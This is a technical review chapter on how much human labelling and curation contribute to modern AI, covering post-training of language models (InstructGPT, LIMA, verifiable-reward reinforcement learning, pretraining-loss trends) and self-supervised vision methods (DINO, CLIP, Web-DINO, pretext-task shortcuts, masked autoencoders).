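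The labels had a large effect, although there were few of them. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

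GPT-3 could already produce some of this behaviour. When Ouyang and colleagues added examples of good answers to its prompt, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 per cent of the time, down from 85 per cent. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, 250 of which they wrote themselves. People rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style to use. That would explain why a few thousand labels can change so much, but people preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57 per cent of cases, and the difference may involve more than style.

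Preference labels also have limits that collecting more of them will not remove. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. A person who can't tell whether an answer is true may reward one that merely sounds right.

Some developers have tried to replace part of this human work with model judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model compare answers using a short list of written principles, then trained another model on those comparisons. People no longer labelled which answers were harmful, but they still labelled which were helpful, and they wrote the principles.

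### Answers that a program can check

Long tasks are hard to teach through demonstrations because the web has plenty of finished programs and proofs but far fewer records of the failed commands and abandoned ideas that led to them, and writing such records by hand is slow. Developers now rely heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

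In one experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers to mathematics problems and for programs that passed tests, without using any demonstrations. The model's accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

The method compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives correct attempts +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. It then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

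If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed at least occasionally. A model with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof, so this is one way prediction reduces the need for labels even in reinforcement learning.

The method still uses some human answers. Somebody has to write the problem and usually the correct result, but one short answer can be used to grade any number of attempts, including long ones that no person has written out. For programming, many of the checks already exist. SWE-Gym, which Pan, Wang and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,438 tasks from open-source projects, and solutions can be checked with the projects' own tests. Like Whisper's web transcripts, those tests serve as labels that require little new manual work.

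DeepSeek also found that rewarding only correctness did not produce a usable product, because the model mixed languages and its reasoning was hard to read. For the released version, the company first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and later fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated and filtered by models.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. The pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning, which suggests the ability was already there. But *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for much longer and reported solutions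 to problems that the original model failed no matter how often it tried. The answer probably depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, and the first study tested models that had received little by later standards.

Many valuable tasks, such as writing medical advice, have no answer that a program can check. For these tasks, developers can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, and have a second model grade the answer on each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. Writing good criteria takes expertise. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

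### What the remaining labels cost

AI developers now use far fewer human answers per task, but their spending on those answers has grown enough to support an industry. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which sells human-written and human-rated data to developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and that its competitor Scale AI had $870 million. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. That October another supplier, Mercor, said it was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 experts, including doctors, lawyers and bankers.

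These sums are consistent with the savings that ULMFiT and GPT-3 achieved, because next-word prediction mostly replaced cheap labels, such as whether a review is positive. Developers now pay for answers that a pretrained model cannot yet produce or judge, and the people who can provide them are expensive. The useful questions also get harder as models improve.

### What the 2026 record of pretraining loss adds

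Pretraining loss can be measured without human labels, so comparing it with models' abilities gives a rough idea of how much prediction contributes to them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for its models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor. A predictor can compress text by giving likelier words shorter codes. A word with probability 1/8 takes three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Pachocki argues that the other training methods mostly make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining.

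The test data were code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluator METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability models gave the correct next token therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year at first and then by 17 per cent a year.

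Ability still grew a great deal during the slow period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

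Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this effect for 19 open-weight reasoning models. A linear formula predicted each model's score on a broad capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress (range 35 to 75 per cent) happened without any improvement in prediction. The release date stands for everything else that changed over time, so this half includes more than the effect of human labels. The share may differ for closed models.

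Training after pretraining still matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that forecast leaves out reinforcement learning, which Kaplan credits with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful and honest. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge.

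The reason the loss began to fall faster is less certain. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Measurement problems could also contribute, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the set of test code was small, and newer models train on more code. The last is less of a concern because Ivanov got much the same result for open models whether he measured loss on code or on web pages.

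Broad measures of ability did not show the same sudden change. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so better prediction would not necessarily raise scores immediately.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that AI capabilities began improving faster around the time developers started using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length. One of its four measures showed no such change. On that measure, models had five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. If that explains the exception, the gains from later training depend partly on which tasks developers choose to train on,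 much as the gains from labels always have.

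## Web-DINO and CLIP: what captions and image selection contribute

CLIP, a method that OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder on web images and their captions. Developers who want a language model to answer questions about pictures have mostly used CLIP or one of its successors, because encoders trained on images alone did worse. But CLIP had also trained on far more images. To test whether the captions or the number of images explained the difference, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of encoder on the same two billion web images. The image-only encoders did worse at small sizes but matched the others at 5 billion parameters. Captions were therefore less necessary than they had seemed, but the choice of images, which people make, mattered a great deal.

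### Self-distillation in DINO

DINO is a view-matching method that Meta introduced in 2021. It has no negatives. Instead, it trains one copy of a network, the student, to agree with another copy, the teacher:

1. The program cuts large and small crops from each photograph. The latest version, DINOv3, uses two large crops and eight small ones.
2. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them.
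3. Each copy turns a crop into probabilities over a long list of categories. Nobody defines these categories, which mean nothing at the start and acquire a meaning during training.
4. The program adjusts the student so that its probabilities for one crop come closer to the teacher's probabilities for another crop of the same photograph.
5. The program then moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, so the teacher is a running average of recent students.

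If the teacher gives category *k* the probability *p*ₖ and the student gives it *q*ₖ, the loss is

ℓ = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ.

Suppose the teacher assigns three categories probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.80 if the student matched the teacher exactly. DINO's teacher has never been trained on labels, unlike the teacher in SimCLR v2, which had already learned from them.

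To prevent collapse, DINO subtracts each category's average score from the teacher's output, so no category can always get the highest score. It also sharpens the teacher's probabilities, so they can't all become equal. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. This trains the representation of each part of the image as well as the whole.

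### Caption matching in CLIP

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Its loss has the same form as SimCLR's, but each photograph is paired with its caption, and the negatives are the other captions in the batch. The loss also matches captions to photographs. Fan and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the encoders had to match each photograph to one of 32,768 captions.

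Captions are loose labels that, like Whisper's transcripts, are easy to collect. They also contain names. If the captions of a red car and a blue car both include "Ford Mustang", training encourages CLIP to give the two photographs similar representations. Training a model to match two crops of the same photograph doesn't encourage this.

CLIP can also classify photographs without labelled examples, by checking whether a photograph is closer to "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". An image-only encoder may separate dogs from cats just as well, but nothing connects its clusters to words. Fan and colleagues call this the main limitation of image-only models. Developers can add the connection later. For DINOv3, Meta froze the image encoder, put two small layers on top and trained a text encoder to match captions to the output of those layers.

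### The same images with and without captions

Fan and colleagues took their images from MetaCLIP, a public reconstruction of CLIP's training data. They trained CLIP on the images and their captions, and used DINOv2's method to train encoders called Web-DINO on the images alone. To test an encoder, they froze it and connected it to a language model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the language model and the connection on a large set of questions and answers about images. They used 16 tests, four of each type: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions that require reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions, such as where objects are.

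The table gives average scores after training on two billion images.

| Parameters | All tests: Web-DINO | All tests: CLIP | Text and charts: Web-DINO | Text and charts: CLIP | Vision-centric: Web-DINO | Vision-centric: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 36.5 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 | 26.8 | 36.1 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 28.3 | 36.8 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
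| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 59.8 | 54.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 61.5 | 55.4 |

Web-DINO gained almost five points as it grew, while CLIP barely changed. Web-DINO's overall lead at the largest size is small. CLIP's score on one mathematics test fell from 20.1 to 11.8 between the 2-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, enough to move the overall average by half a point. It is safer to say that the methods were about equal overall at the two largest sizes, with CLIP better at reading text and Web-DINO better at vision-centric questions.

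Training the largest Web-DINO for longer, until it had processed eight billion images in about four passes through the collection, raised its score on text and charts to 39.4 and its overall average to 55.2. Fan and colleagues report that this closed the gap on text with a CLIP model of the same size. But the extra training lowered its linear probe score from 49.1 to 42.1 on ADE20K, a test of identifying what kind of object each pixel belongs to.

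A masked autoencoder with 5 billion parameters, trained on the same images, scored lower than Web-DINO overall, at 51.5, but higher on text and charts, at 32.7. It probably did better on these because a network can't redraw the hidden part of a printed word without representing the shapes of its letters.

### Which images the encoder learns from

Web-DINO improved with size when pretrained on web images, but not when pretrained on ImageNet alone, where it averaged 46.4 with 1 billion parameters and 46.3 with 5 billion. On one test of reading text, the ImageNet models scored below 5 at every size, while the models trained on web images rose from 9.4 to 22.1 over the same range. ImageNet photographs mostly show objects and contain little writing. The ImageNet models also had less training, with 300 passes over 1.28 million photographs, or 384 million images in total, compared with two billion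 for the others. The difference in results may therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the variety of the images.

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to filter web images. About half contained readable text, and 1.3 per cent met a stricter test of containing a chart, table or document with readable text. They trained a Web-DINO encoder with 2 billion parameters on each set, and kept the amount of training fixed by repeating images until each encoder had processed two billion images.

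| Encoder and training images | All tests | General | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts, tables and documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

Web-DINO trained on about 26 million well-chosen images read text better than a CLIP model trained on all two billion images and their captions, but its score on general questions fell by two points. CLIP might also have improved if it had trained on the selected images, so this comparison does not test the two methods on equal terms. It does show that choosing images can have as large an effect as adding captions.

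Language also influenced which images Web-DINO trained on, although the model never trained on captions. The model that picked out the charts had learned from text, and MetaCLIP's builders had selected web images by matching their captions against a long list of concepts. Fan and colleagues leave uncurated collections to future work.

### What captions add at a smaller scale

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, made a similar comparison with a much smaller network and 10 million images. They trained CLIP and DINO for 20 passes over the same images, then measured accuracy with linear probes:

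| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Species of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Species of bird | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Models of car | 74.7% | 54.1% |

Captions made little difference for broad categories but a very large difference for cars, where SimCLR was also weak. To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that one encoder represented as similar and the other as different. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object or the same printed words, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. The same car model can come in many colours, so grouping cars by colour doesn't help identify the model. Colour may be more useful for flowers, the one fine-grained test where DINO led.

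When Liu and colleagues connected the encoders to a language model, CLIP scored 47.5 per cent on reading text in images and DINO scored 40.0. Their scores were within half a point on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. The tie on documents and charts is surprising because these also contain text, but both encoders scored only about 33 per cent there, so perhaps neither could read them well. Giving CLIP a different matching loss slightly lowered its average score, as did giving it a pretrained text encoder.

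Neither study varied the number of labels, so neither measures how many labels a caption can replace. The result for cars still suggests that captions replace some, because DINO was 20 points behind even with all of the car dataset's roughly 8,000 labelled photographs.

### DINOv3 and later encoders

DINOv3, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, is Meta's attempt to get the benefits of long training without the damage seen in Web-DINO. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that as training went on, the network got better at classifying whole images, but the representation of each patch came to resemble that of the whole image. To repair this, they took an early version of the teacher, whose patch representations were still distinct, and used it to compute the similarity between every two patches of an image. They then penalised the student when its own similarities differed from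 these. The penalty, helped somewhat by sharper images, raised the linear-probe score on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7.

The final DINOv3 model scored 55.9, compared with 42.7 for both Web-DINO and SigLIP 2, a caption-trained encoder from Google. DINOv3 was also better at estimating how far away things are. A caption usually describes the picture as a whole, so training an encoder to match captions does little to make it record exactly where each object ends. Siméoni and colleagues describe DINOv3 as comparable to CLIP's successors at classifying whole images.

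Caption-trained encoders still do best when developers connect them to small language models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 encoders with each of three language models and ranked the 210 pairs by average score on 11 tests. Pairs with caption-trained encoders took the first 46 places. The top pair, which used SigLIP 2, scored 55.0, and the best DINOv2 pair scored 44.4. Much of the gap came from reading text in images. On questions about text in photographs, the top pair scored 47.8 and the DINOv2 pair scored 10.7. The DINOv2 pair was better at not reporting absent objects, scoring 88.8 against 84.9.

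These encoders had trained on different images, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of captions. It also doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues, whose image-only encoders needed 5 billion parameters to catch up. Yang and colleagues tested DINOv3 and Web-DINO encoders with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and neither reached the top 60.

Some developers now train the vision encoder from scratch along with the language model, or leave it out. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares these options using the same total computation for each. Models with no part dedicated to vision did worse, even when the rest of the network was larger to compensate. Vision-only modules inside the language model's early layers worked about as well as a separate encoder placed before it.

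### How DINOv2's images were chosen

Meta trained DINOv2 without labels on 142 million images that it had selected rather than taken from the web at random. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), Meta started with collections that people had already curated and about 1.2 billion web images. An encoder pretrained without labels turned every image into a representation, and a program searched for web images whose representations were close to those of the curated images.

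Fan and colleagues reproduce the list of sources for the 142 million images. The program added 32 similar web images for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and four for each of the 14 million photographs in a larger version of ImageNet. These additions and the larger version itself make up nearly four fifths of the total. The program also collected about a million similar images for each of several smaller datasets, including the sets of cars, birds, aircraft and pets that researchers use to test encoders. The bird images were selected using only 5,994 photographs.

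The program started from the training photographs in these datasets, not the test photographs, and did not use the labels. But DINOv2's scores on them benefited because the kind of picture in the tests was known when the training images were selected. Someone with an unusual task and no curated collection to start from would not have that benefit.

Siméoni and colleagues measured how much such selection matters by training the same network on different selections from 17 billion Instagram images. On unselected images, a linear probe reached 84.8 per cent on ImageNet and 70.1 per cent on iNaturalist, a test of recognising species. Choosing images by their similarity to curated datasets raised these scores to 86.7 and 86.0. Grouping the images into clusters and drawing evenly from them, without aiming at any dataset, gave 85.4 and 81.3. Balancing the images alone therefore produced most of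 the improvement on species, perhaps because rare animals and plants are underrepresented on Instagram. However, the clusters were based on DINOv2's representations, so even this method depended on some of the earlier choices.

### Lao's case that unlabelled does not mean unsupervised

Lao (2026), in *Position*, develops Hernandez-Garcia's objection to the word "unsupervised" for computer vision and identifies where human judgement enters even without labels. Photographers decide what to photograph and usually centre it in the frame. Dataset builders choose which pictures to include and, for ImageNet, which categories to cover. Even ordinary image searches return very regular pictures. Lao searched for "tiger" and "cup" and got mostly centred tigers in standard poses and cups with their handles on the right.

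The designer of the training method then decides which changes to a picture should not matter, as SimCLR's designers did with colour. Mirroring a photograph is harmless for recognising dogs, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign. View matching also assumes that two crops of a photograph show the same thing. This is usually true if the photograph has a tiger in the centre, but one crop of a street might show a bus and another a tree.

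Lao supports this with results from the DINO family. Accuracy on ImageNet rose with the number of pretraining images as long as they were centred on objects, but dropped when the larger collection contained more generic images. Lao concludes that the training method no longer suited the data. The drop could also be partly or entirely because ImageNet itself consists of object-centred photographs, which the generic images resembled less.

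Lao acknowledges that some of the structure encoders learn from does not come from human choices. For example, objects move independently of their background, and two photographs of a room from different angles must obey the same geometry. Lao objects that papers call a method "unsupervised" without saying which assumptions it needs. Such papers also increasingly start from an existing pretrained encoder, often DINO or CLIP. If a new method then finds objects without labels, the ability may have come from that encoder and the photographs used to train it.

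Lao discusses four replies. One is that every learning system depends on human choices, so the distinction is only about words. Lao agrees that learning without assumptions is impossible, but sees this as a reason to state them, since otherwise nobody can tell when a method will fail. Others might say that users' photographs are also centred, so a method should take advantage of this. Lao does not object, provided researchers describe what they rely on.

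A more practical objection is that only performance matters. Lao answers that good scores on familiar benchmarks may not carry over to a new field, and that knowing a method's assumptions helps predict whether they will. Lao also argues that stating these assumptions would let researchers compare methods on the terms they were designed for, rather than split the field into incomparable methods. The proposed remedy is a short statement of where the images came from, how the researchers filtered them, which augmentations they used and whether they tuned anything on the test data.

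Lao's argument is convincing, but Lao doesn't say how much each choice contributes. Siméoni and colleagues partly answer this for image selection, which added about two points on ImageNet and 16 on species. A count of the labels used in fine-tuning leaves out the work of selecting images. But one selection can serve thousands of later tasks, so the work per task may be tiny.

### More varied images can mean more labels per task

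A representation that serves many tasks may be less accurate on a particular one. In *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) pretrained a small network, ResNet-18, on photographs much like those in CIFAR-10. They then repeated the pretraining, adding house numbers, traffic signs and shrunken ImageNet photographs one after another. The average accuracy of linear probes over all four collections rose from 18.3 to 20.1 per cent, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.5 to 76.4 per cent.

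Their explanation is that a representation has limited capacity. Suppose each of *T* tasks depends on some features that all the tasks share and an equal number that only it uses. In their simplified linear model, the squares of the weights an encoder gives its features have a fixed maximum sum. An encoder pretrained for one task can give each of that task's features a weight of 1. An encoder pretrained for all *T* tasks still gives the shared features a weight of 1, but it has to divide the rest of the total among the features specific to each task, so each of those gets a weight of 1/√*T*.

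With four tasks, the special features shrink to half their size. A linear probe then needs weights twice as large to use them, and setting large weights reliably takes more labels. With *m* labels, the bound on the probe's error is proportional to √(*T*/*m*), so keeping the same guarantee for *T* tasks takes *T* times as many labels, for example 400 instead of 100 for four tasks. The specialised encoder, by contrast, lacks the special features of the other three tasks.

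The experiment measured accuracy with a fixed set of labels, so it does not confirm that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to *T*. The loss of accuracy from more varied pretraining also nearly disappeared when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the network on all of CIFAR-10's labels. Accuracy was 93.6 per cent after the narrowest pretraining and 92.9 per cent after the most varied. Continuing to match views of the CIFAR-10 photographs during fine-tuning raised accuracy after the most varied pretraining to 93.7 per cent.

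Fan and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet. Their encoders pretrained on varied web images beat those pretrained on ImageNet, even at recognising ImageNet's own categories. This may be because their encoders had more capacity, with at least 1 billion parameters compared with about 11 million for a ResNet-18.

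## Image puzzles and missing pixels: pretext tasks solved without useful features

An encoder can do well on its pretext task and still learn little that a later task needs. It may solve the pretext task from a clue that doesn't require recognising anything in the picture, or rely on one easy feature and learn little else. It may also store whatever accounts for most of the variation in the pixels, which may not determine the label. Researchers have found all three problems with images, and some newer methods try to avoid the last one by not predicting pixels.

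### Puzzles made from photographs

Between 2015 and 2018, before view matching became the standard approach, researchers designed puzzles that a program could make and grade by itself:

- **Relative position.** The network sees two patches of a photograph and picks which of eight neighbouring positions the second one occupies.
- **Jigsaw.** The program shuffles nine patches into one of 100 fixed orders, and the network identifies the order.
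- **Colouring.** The network predicts the colours of a photograph from a grey version.
- **Rotation.** The program turns a photograph by a multiple of 90 degrees, and the network identifies the angle.

Each puzzle seems to require some knowledge of objects. A network that recognises a cat's ears and eyes can place the ears above the eyes, and one that recognises people can detect when they are upside down.

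Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, introduced the relative-position puzzle. Their network chose the right position for 38.4 per cent of patch pairs, about as well as people do, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Using only patches from inside objects raised the score only to 39.2 per cent, so the network had learned about as much from the layout of the rest of the scene as from the objects.

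Pretraining on the puzzle did help with other tasks. On PASCAL VOC, a test of finding objects in photographs, it raised average precision from 39.8 to 46.3, while pretraining with ImageNet's labels gave 54.2. The two methods did equally well at estimating which way surfaces face, with average errors of 33.2 degrees for the puzzle and 33.3 for the labels. Doersch and colleagues suggest that for a network trained to name objects, recording an object's geometry is of little use once the object has been identified.

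### Colour fringes and other clues

A line or texture that continues from one patch into the next reveals their relative positions. To prevent this, Doersch and colleagues left a gap of half a patch between them and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. Even so, when they searched for patches with similar representations, some matches came from the same place in other photographs, regardless of what the patches showed.

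The cause was *chromatic aberration*. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, so in some cameras the green part of the picture is a little smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves green and magenta fringes along edges. A network that detects the fringes can locate each patch in the photograph, and therefore infer the patches' relative position.

To test this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict where in a photograph a patch came from. On the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the difference between green and magenta raised the error to 0.321. Another fix, replacing two of the three colour channels with noise, worked about as well for pretraining.

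*Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) reports that networks also solved jigsaws by using the average brightness and contrast of neighbouring patches. To prevent this, the method gave every patch the same average brightness and contrast, left gaps between patches, and included grey photographs in training. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) added a blur that affects only the colours. For example, it replaces a green fringe around a goldfish with the fish's own red.

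In all these cases, somebody had to notice the clue before removing it. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) instead trains a second network to alter the images to make the puzzle harder. For relative position, this network mostly altered colour fringes. For jigsaws, it changed colours near the image borders, which suggests that networks had been matching colours across patch edges.

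### High puzzle scores and poor representations

*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) tested whether encoders that do better at the relative-position, jigsaw and rotation puzzles also learn better features, as measured by ImageNet accuracy. The puzzle score gave some indication of accuracy among different widths of the same architecture, but not across architectures, so developers cannot rely on it to choose between architectures without labels.

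The clearest failure was a wide version of VGG, an older convolutional network. It identified rotations better than any other network tested, yet a linear probe on its representation scored only 22.7 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 53.7 for the best network, a RevNet. When trained with labels, VGG reached 75.0 per cent and the RevNet 74.4, so VGG was not a bad architecture in general.

The difference probably comes from what the last layers discard. VGG's middle layers gave better representations than its final ones, perhaps because the later layers kept only what the puzzle required. A RevNet's blocks are reversible, meaning each block's input can be recovered exactly from its output, so information is preserved through to the end. This design raised accuracy by more than five points after pretraining on rotation, but it did not consistently help with the other tasks. The best puzzle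 also varied by architecture, with relative position ranking first for one kind of ResNet and rotation for the RevNet.

Some puzzles do not suit the images they are applied to. *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (2020) found that rotation was the best of four pretext tasks on three groups of datasets but did worse than random weights on biological images. This is probably because a cell under a microscope has no right way up. On two of the other groups, including everyday internet photographs, rotation pretraining with a linear probe matched or beat fully supervised training when only a tenth of the labels were available.

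### One easy feature crowding out others

View matching has a related problem even when the clue is a real feature of the picture. SimCLR distorts colours because otherwise a network can match crops by colour alone. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2021) deliberately made features compete by overlaying handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs, with the same digit in both views of a photograph. As they increased the number of different digit images, the encoder got better at recognising digits and worse at recognising what was in the photographs.

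In another test, Chen, Luo and Li attached the same few random bits to both views of an image, which was enough to stop the encoder from learning much about the image itself. Ten bits allow 1,024 codes, so in a batch of 4,096 photographs, comparing codes alone narrows the candidates for the matching view to about four. The loss is then already low, and learning to recognise dogs would reduce it only a little further. They also placed handwritten digits of different sizes on one canvas and found that a large digit can similarly keep the encoder from learning about a small one.

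Robinson and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?* that harder negatives, an obvious remedy, improved some features but weakened others. They proposed *implicit feature modification*, which makes the matching harder in whatever way most reduces the encoder's current performance. Its simplest form subtracts a small amount from the similarity between partners and adds the same amount to the similarity with every negative.

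In the earlier SimCLR example, the similarities were 0.8 for the partner and 0.6 and 0.1 for the negatives, and the loss was 0.13 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the partner's similarity by 0.1 and raising each negative's by 0.1 gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The partner and the closer negative now have the same similarity, and the loss rises to 0.70. The features that solved the original task no longer solve this one, so the encoder can reduce the loss by learning others. Robinson and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary and modified losses, which reduced the crowding and improved results on photographs and medical scans. However, this method cannot favor the features a particular task needs, because training still uses no information about that task.

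### Masked autoencoders

Filling in missing pixels avoids this kind of competition, because an encoder that recorded only the digit could not redraw the rest of the photograph. The best-known method of this kind is the masked autoencoder of He and colleagues:

1. The program divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them at random.
2. The encoder, a transformer, processes only the 49 visible patches.
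3. A smaller network, the *decoder*, receives the encoder's output along with a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels.
4. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels of the hidden patches.

Hiding three quarters of the photograph matters because neighbouring patches are very similar. If only a few patches were missing, the network could fill them in by extending nearby colours and lines.

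### Why pixel error favours the background

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that reconstruction still rewards the wrong content. Suppose every picture consists of two independent quantities, and the encoder can store only one number. The first quantity is background brightness, with a variance of 9. The second is a mark that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a variance of 1.

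If the encoder stores the brightness, the decoder can reproduce the background exactly, and its best prediction for the mark is the average, zero. The squared error is then 1 out of a total variance of 10, so the encoder keeps 90 per cent of the variance. If the encoder stores the mark instead, the error is 9. Training to reduce the error therefore leads the encoder to store the brightness. But the background is independent of the animal, so a probe trained on this representation does no better than chance, however many labels it gets.

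The best linear autoencoder provably performs principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. An encoder with room for two numbers would keep both the background and the mark, but it would learn them at different speeds. In a simple linear model trained by gradient descent, the gap between the current and the ideal weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance. If the background has nine times the variance of the mark, the gap for the mark is still at 60 per cent of its starting value when the gap for the background has fallen to 1 per cent. In real images the variances differ by far more than 9 to 1, which may help explain why masked autoencoders keep improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet.

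To test the argument on images, Balestriero and LeCun removed some directions of variation from TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, and trained a classifier with labels on the rest. Keeping only the top directions, which explain 90 per cent of the pixel variance, gave 45 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was higher, at 55 per cent, with only the bottom directions, although these explain only about 20 per cent of the variance. The top directions mostly hold broad areas of light and colour, while the lower ones hold edges and fine texture. For images without backgrounds, such as handwritten digits, the top directions were much more useful for classification.

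A second experiment shows that reconstruction error does not determine how useful a representation is. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories and gave one of each pair an extra loss for predicting the images' labels. The two could have the same reconstruction error, on both training and new images, while classification accuracy ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. The information needed to predict the labels accounts for so little of the pixel variance that leaving it out hardly changes the error.

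Masking helps by changing which features the model learns to store. According to Balestriero and LeCun, it raised the masked autoencoder's ImageNet accuracy without fine-tuning from about 50 to 74 per cent. In their linear analysis, adding ordinary random noise to the pixels does not affect performance on the later task. It is difficult to choose a good mask without labels, because the best size of the hidden patches varied between datasets and masking whole patches worsened results on handwritten digits.

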